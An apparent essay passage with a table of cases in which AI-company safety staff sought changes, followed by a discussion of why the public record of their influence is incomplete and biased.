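| Case | What insiders wanted | What followed | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Computing power for safety research | A promise of 20 per cent, then the end of the team | Leike's public account and Fortune's unnamed sources |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | OpenAI stopped enforcing them | Altman's apology a day after Vox's story |
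| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Safe ways to report danger | A California law with some of the protections | Similar contents, among many other pressures |
| Google's military work, 2018 | No work on Project Maven | Google let the contract end, and dropped its weapons promise in 2025 | Remarks by the head of its cloud business |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help in slowing AI | Two companies paused some training | Timing, and the opinion of some in the industry |
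| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | An end to the race | Five chief executives called for a slowdown | Timing and press accounts |
| Embedded review at Anthropic, 2026 | An outside evaluator inside the company | The review took place | METR's report |

The public record probably understates what safety researchers have changed inside AI companies. Researchers who resign in protest usually explain why, and journalists report it, but those who persuade a manager to add a test, delay a feature or drop a dangerous experiment seldom say so. The details are confidential, and the colleagues involved may prefer to treat the decision as their own.

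Confidentiality also hides failures, since an employee who asks for a delay, does not get it and stays at the company leaves no more trace than one who succeeds. Bensinger and Seetharaman report, citing unnamed sources, that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown uneasy about the next models and less confident that their companies can oversee them. Most of these employees have not resigned or written anything in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden successes outnumber the hidden failures, so the silence is not evidence for either side.

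The people who do speak also have interests. Those who resigned may want to show that staying was hopeless, and those who stayed may want to believe they could do some good there. Companies benefit from presenting a safety measure as their own idea, and may also benefit from praising their safety staff. The evidence is stronger when someone with less at stake confirms the account, as METR did for the embedded review, or when the company gave way soon after a specific public demand, as OpenAI did over the exit agreements.

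Historians of the hydrogen bomb could check such accounts against the minutes of the General Advisory Committee and its members' letters, which the government eventually released. A private company has no general duty to open its archives. Most of what the public knows about Sutskever's memorandum against Altman comes from a lawsuit and emerged two years after the event. Until lawsuits bring out more records, the only written accounts of a safety team's arguments with its managers will usually be those the company chooses to publish or someone takes the risk of disclosing.
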